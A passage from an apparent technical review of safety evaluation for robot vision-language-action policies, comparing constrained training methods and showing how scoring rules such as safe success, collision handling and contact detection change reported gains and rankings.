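| Safety-CHORES, navigation | 45 | 59 | 65 | 68 |
| Safety-CHORES, fetching | 15 | 34 | 60 | 49 |
| Robot arm, reaching | 10 | 34 | 25 | 45 |

Much of the gain may come from the richer training signal. Tayal and Nambi also trained ShieldVLA with a margin that has only two values, collision and no collision. On the four tasks with both versions, ShieldVLA's lead over SafeVLA is about 14 points with the vision-language model and 5 points with the two-value margin. The effect varies by task, and on fetching, the two-value margin scored 11 points higher.

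The switching rule has better support. For the wheeled robot, Tayal and Nambi kept the same critic and margins but applied them at every step as a penalty with a multiplier. Safe success was 33%, compared with 54% for the switching rule. The way training applies a safety signal can evidently matter a great deal, but both versions are constrained, so this test doesn't compare a constraint with none. Widening the safety threshold eventually reduced success, which fell from 46% to 37% on the simple car task when δ was raised from 0.05 to 0.20.

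It is doubtful that Tayal and Nambi trained an otherwise identical policy without the constraint. They describe their "unconstrained" policy as ordinary fine-tuning without a safety mechanism, and they write that all methods had the same amount of training. However, its 30% on the wheeled robot matches the roughly 30% they list elsewhere for a policy trained only by imitation. Its cost on fetching, 14.1 per episode, is close to the 13.97 that Zhang and colleagues measured for SPOC, which was trained by imitation. FLaRe, which did practice without a constraint, had a cost of 43.36 on that task.

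If the "unconstrained" policy learned only by imitation, SafeVLA's leads of 14 and 19 points over it on the two Safety-CHORES tasks include the benefits of both reinforcement learning and the constraint. SafeVLA's large reduction in cost compared with FLaRe does not depend on these figures.

### Other constrained training in 2026

In some comparisons from 2026, constrained methods had lower success rates than unconstrained ones. Lou and colleagues compared SafeLoop with a safety baseline trained by reinforcement learning, which completed 53.9% of tasks, fewer than either OpenVLA-OFT or π0 completed without any protection. The baseline had few hazards, so its training may have improved safety while lowering task success. But it may also have received little tuning, since it was a baseline in another method's paper. Too little tuning could also make an unconstrained baseline look weak.

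Similarly, in Tayal and Nambi's results, VisionCBF, an earlier method based on control barrier functions, had the lowest cost of any method on Safety-CHORES navigation, but its safe success was 24%, compared with 45% for the "unconstrained" policy. A robot that avoids violations without reaching its goal would produce this combination. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, warn of the same problem in simulated driving, where a low cost per episode can favor policies that make little progress.

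Tetteh and Fleming also show that a method can work for a different reason than its designers expected. They added scores from CLIP, a network that matches images with text, to constrained driving policies, hoping the scores would warn of collisions before they happened. In heavy traffic, the share of catastrophic episodes fell from 31.6% to 19.4%. But on another driving task, they found no evidence that the scores gave advance warning, and the added term had almost no effect on the Lagrange multiplier.

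Even when every condition on the list is equal, two training runs can differ because of their random seeds. *Seeing Before Colliding* (2026) reports six runs of the same constrained method, PPO-Lagrangian, on a simple simulated car. The average costs were 35.1, 28.8 and 20.1 for three runs after one million steps, and 12.9, 3.1 and 45.4 for three runs after two million. Each run had only 20 test episodes, and these are costs, not success rates. *SafeDojo*, like the SafeVLA paper, reports only one score per method on each task, so its gains of 2 or 3 points might not recur after retraining.

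## How success is scored

Some papers report task success, others report safe success, and several call both "success". Changing only the scoring rule can reverse the ranking of two policies.

### How two policies swap places

Suppose policy A completes 70% of its episodes and touches something in 40% of those. Policy B completes 65% and touches something in 10% of those. Call this second figure contact among successes: the share of successful episodes that include contact. Then

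safe success = task success × (1 − contact among successes)

policy A: 70 × 0.6 = 42%

policy B: 65 × 0.9 = 58.5%

Switching from policy A to policy B lowers task success by 5 points and raises safe success by 16.5. Policy B could complete as few as 47% of its episodes and still match A on safe success. Readers therefore can't tell from a large gain in safe success whether task success rose or fell.

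Excluding unsafe successes can also change how real policies rank. *SafeVLA-Bench* tests two VLA models on the LIBERO tabletop tasks. GR00T-N1.7 completes 94.2% of episodes and π0-FAST completes 86.6%, but without the unsafe successes the rates are 70.2% and 71.6%, which puts π0-FAST slightly ahead. In *SafeDojo*, the unconstrained method WMPO leads SafeVLA by 6.4 points in task success at Level I, but the two tie on safe success at about 45%.

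Nguyen and colleagues extended their run-time method so that, at one point in an episode, it simulates a few continuations of each candidate action before choosing one. The robot completed 101 of 172 fetching tasks with or without the extension, but safe successes, meaning tasks completed without a violation, rose from 48 to 52.

### Four ways a collision can lower the score

A collision can turn a success into a failure through the definition of success, the rules of the episode or the simulated physics. Let f be the share of successes with contact that become failures in this way. The measured rate is then

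measured success = task success × (1 − f × contact among successes)

At f = 0 this is the plain task success rate, and at f = 1 it is the safe success rate. The table shows how policies A and B score under four rules. The values of f in the middle two rows are invented for illustration.

| Effect of a collision | f | Policy A (%) | Policy B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 70.0 | 65.0 |
| Uses up steps | 0.3 | 61.6 | 63.1 |
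| Stops the robot | 0.6 | 53.2 | 61.1 |
| Ends the episode, or rules out success by definition | 1 | 42.0 | 58.5 |

The policies tie at f ≈ 0.23. Above that value, B has the higher "success rate", although neither policy has changed.

Zou and colleagues count an episode of VLA-Stem as a success only if there is no contact, and Tayal and Nambi do the same for ShieldVLA. Adding this requirement changes only the label on an episode; the robot moves the same way. The label may record real harm, such as a broken glass, but the success rate can rise under this definition without the robot completing more tasks, if more of the tasks it completes are free of contact.

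Ending the episode at the first collision also sets f to 1. Task success then equals safe success, so a paper that reports "task success" is in effect reporting safe success. The rule is realistic for a drone that crashes or a robot whose bumper triggers an emergency stop, but it is only a scoring convention for an arm that nudges a carton and could have carried on. It also affects the cost figures, because it limits each episode to one collision. In Tayal and Nambi's version of Safety-CHORES, an episode ends on success, after 600 steps or at a "hard-failure event". If hard-failure events include serious collisions, their failure counts partly reflect this rule.

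Failures at a step limit depend on both the robot's behavior and the benchmark's rules. A robot that pushes against a cabinet loses time, but the benchmark's designers decide how much time to allow. Pham and colleagues attribute 19% of StreamVLN's net gain from the collision guard to episodes that had previously reached the 500-action limit. On the longer routes of RxR-CE, ETP-R1 used up its 15 planning decisions in 80.9% of episodes without the guard and 55.8% with it. Repeating such a test with twice the limit would show how many of the failed robots were slow rather than trapped.

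Blocked movement comes closest to a real consequence, because walls do stop robots. So does an arm knocking a carton onto its target in a physics simulator. Both failures happen before anyone scores the episode, but they are only as realistic as the simulator.

Blocking also makes contact among successes a misleading measure of safety on its own. When Pham and colleagues switched StreamVLN from sliding to blocking, contact among successes fell from 38.5% to 17.6%, but task success halved and safe success fell from 34.4% to 22.8%. Many of the episodes with contact had become failures, so they were no longer counted.

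### What counts as contact

Safe success also depends on how the software detects a collision. Habitat, the simulator in Pham and colleagues' tests, can report directly that an obstacle cut a step short. Some navigation software instead infers a collision when the robot fails to move. With sliding on, a robot that scrapes along a wall still moves, so this second method classified 77.7 to 87.6% of the episodes with contact as clean, depending on the policy. For ETP-R1, 41.7% of successful episodes had contact according to the simulator's report, compared with 6.4% according to the movement test.

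For each of the six policies, most collision steps occurred in failed episodes, with successful episodes accounting for only 1.2 to 42.1%. A method can therefore greatly lower the average number of collisions per episode without reducing collisions in successful episodes.

### Adding safety scores to existing benchmarks

*SafeVLA-Bench*, published in June 2026, tests policies on LIBERO and on the simulated kitchen tasks of RoboCasa-365, keeping the original tasks, success checks and time limits. It records forces, object positions and joint torques during each run and scores safety afterwards. Its task success rates therefore remain comparable with those in other papers.

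An episode counts as unsafe if it breaks any limit that applies to the task. The main limits are:

- a contact force of 200 newtons
- 5 mm of movement by an object that the robot has no reason to touch
- 15 degrees of tilt in an object that could spill
- 2 cm of slip in the gripper
- 87 newton-meters of torque in a joint
- any contact between parts of the arm.

A rule switches off any limit that the robot has to break to complete a task. For example, putting a wine bottle into a rack requires tilting it about 60 degrees, so the tilt limit doesn't apply to that task.

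The benchmark also scores how far the worst violation went. For contact force, the score rises evenly from 0 at 200 newtons to 1 at 400 newtons:

severity = min(1, (force − 200) / 200)

A contact of 201 newtons scores 0.005 and one of 500 newtons scores 1, although both make the episode unsafe.

The developers tested 18 policies on LIBERO and nine on RoboCasa-365. On average, 19.6% of successes were unsafe on LIBERO and 45.9% on RoboCasa-365, where every policy had a rate of at least 38%. Violations occurred in 58% of failed episodes and 22% of successful ones. That fits the idea that violations cause failures, but, like the correlation in SafeVLA's data, it doesn't show which caused which.

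### Rankings by success and by safety

Within a single group of tasks, task success and the share of safe episodes rank only about two-thirds of pairs of policies in the same order. The most successful policy was also the safest in two of the five groups. Among the nine kitchen policies, Xiaomi-Robotics-1 ranked first on task success (81.9%) but sixth on safe episodes (50.1%).

Unlike safe success, the share of safe episodes also counts failures in which the robot stayed within the limits. After subtracting unsafe successes, Xiaomi-Robotics-1 has a safe success rate of 44.2% on the kitchen tasks, the highest of the nine, but its share of safe episodes is only average. A robot that never moved would have a perfect share of safe episodes but no safe successes. The developers checked for this and found that failures in which the robot touched nothing made up at most 7.2% of any policy's episodes.

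Some tasks may be impossible to complete within the limits. In one kitchen task, moving an object from a drawer to the counter, every success by every policy was unsafe, so safe success is zero for all of them. That score may reflect the limits more than the policies.

The rates depend heavily on the chosen limit. Halving the force limit to 100 newtons increases the share of unsafe successes on LIBERO from 19.6% to 37.2%, and raising it to 500 newtons reduces the share to 10.5%. Rankings change less, but with the 500-newton limit, a different policy was safest in all five groups of tasks. Many of the LIBERO force violations last only a twentieth of a second, and the simulator's estimate of such brief impacts may be inaccurate.

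*SafeVLA-Bench* includes a small training experiment. The developers collected pairs of successful attempts by π0.5 from the same starting position, one safe and one unsafe, and trained the model to prefer the safe one. Across three training runs, safe success rose from 85.0% to an average of 90.5%, while task success fell from 99.5% to an average of 98.7%. The best run reached 100% task success and 94.5% safe success. If the developers had published only that run, safety training would have appeared to raise both measures. Task success had almost no room for a real gain because it started at 99.5%.

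### A pilot on a real arm

The developers also tried the idea on an SO-101, a low-cost robot arm, in 40 attempts to put groceries in a box. The policy was SmolVLA, fine-tuned on 200 demonstrations recorded on the same arm. The arm can't measure contact forces, so one of the developers watched the videos and noted a violation whenever the arm moved another object or let the target slip or fall too early.

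The arm completed 26 of the 40 tasks, and four of those successes were unsafe. In all four, the object slipped or dropped before the arm was supposed to release it but still ended up in the box. Task success was therefore 65% and safe success 55%. With only 26 successes, the true share that are unsafe could be from about 6% to 34%.

The arm moved another object in five attempts, four of which failed. Five attempts are too few to show whether moving the object caused the failures, and the pilot did not test a version of the policy with a safety constraint. It does confirm that an ordinary success check overlooks unsafe behavior on physical robots as well as in simulators.

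### Reported gains by measure

The table groups the main gains by the measure used to score them. If a paper's headline result compares two safety methods, the table instead uses an unconstrained policy as the baseline when the paper includes a suitable one.

| Comparison | Measure | Reported gain (points) | Change in task success (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeVLA against FLaRe | Task success | 3.0 | +3.0, could be chance |
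| AEGIS on SafeLIBERO | Task success | 9.7 | +9.7 |
| Collision guard, blocking | Task success | 6.9 to 29.3 | +6.9 to +29.3 |
| CARE on wheeled robots | Task success | 35 | +35 |
| Collision guard, sliding | Safe success | 4.1 to 12.4 | −0.8 to +0.7 |
| SafeDojo against WMPO, Level I | Safe success | 8.4 | +3.9, could be chance |
| π0.5 trained to prefer safe successes | Safe success | 5.5 | −0.8 |
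| VLA-Stem against π0.5, with obstacles | Safe success | 46.6 | Not reported |
| ShieldVLA against SafeVLA | Safe success | 13 | Not reported |

Only AEGIS, CARE and the collision guard with blocking show clear gains when scoring counts task success alone. All three are run-time layers, and they were tested where obstacles often stop the robot or get in the way of the target. Zhang and colleagues also report a gain on this measure for SafeVLA, but it could be due to chance. Nguyen and colleagues found a larger gain in their re-test, but its cause has not been established.

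The published figures for VLA-Stem don't show whether it raises or lowers overall task success. When the robot picked up a cube among fixed obstacles, π0.5 alone completed the task safely in 3.3% of episodes and had a collision in 87.8%. It may also have completed the task in some of the episodes with a collision, so its overall task success could be anywhere from 3.3% to 91.1%. The same calculation gives a range of 52.2% to 75.4% for VLA-Stem, which completed the task safely much more often than π0.5 alone.

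### What a paper should report

Every comparison should report task success and safe success for both policies on the same episodes. The simplest way is to publish the number of safe successes, unsafe successes, safe failures and unsafe failures. For Xiaomi-Robotics-1, these make up 44.2%, 37.7%, 5.9% and 12.2% of episodes, respectively. Readers can then calculate the share of successes that involved contact, which here is 37.7 / 81.9, or 46%, if every violation is counted as contact.

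A paper should also state the collision rule in force:

- whether an obstacle stops the robot or lets it slide past
- whether a collision ends the episode or rules out success
- how many steps the robot has
- how the software detects contact, and how much force or movement it ignores.

Pham and colleagues recommend reporting both collision steps and separate contacts, since one can fall while the other rises. Their guard cut OmniNav's collision steps from 18.7 to 7.1 per episode, but separate contacts rose from 3.4 to 6.3.

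Researchers who claim that a constraint raised task success should publish the outcome of each episode, so that others can run a paired test.
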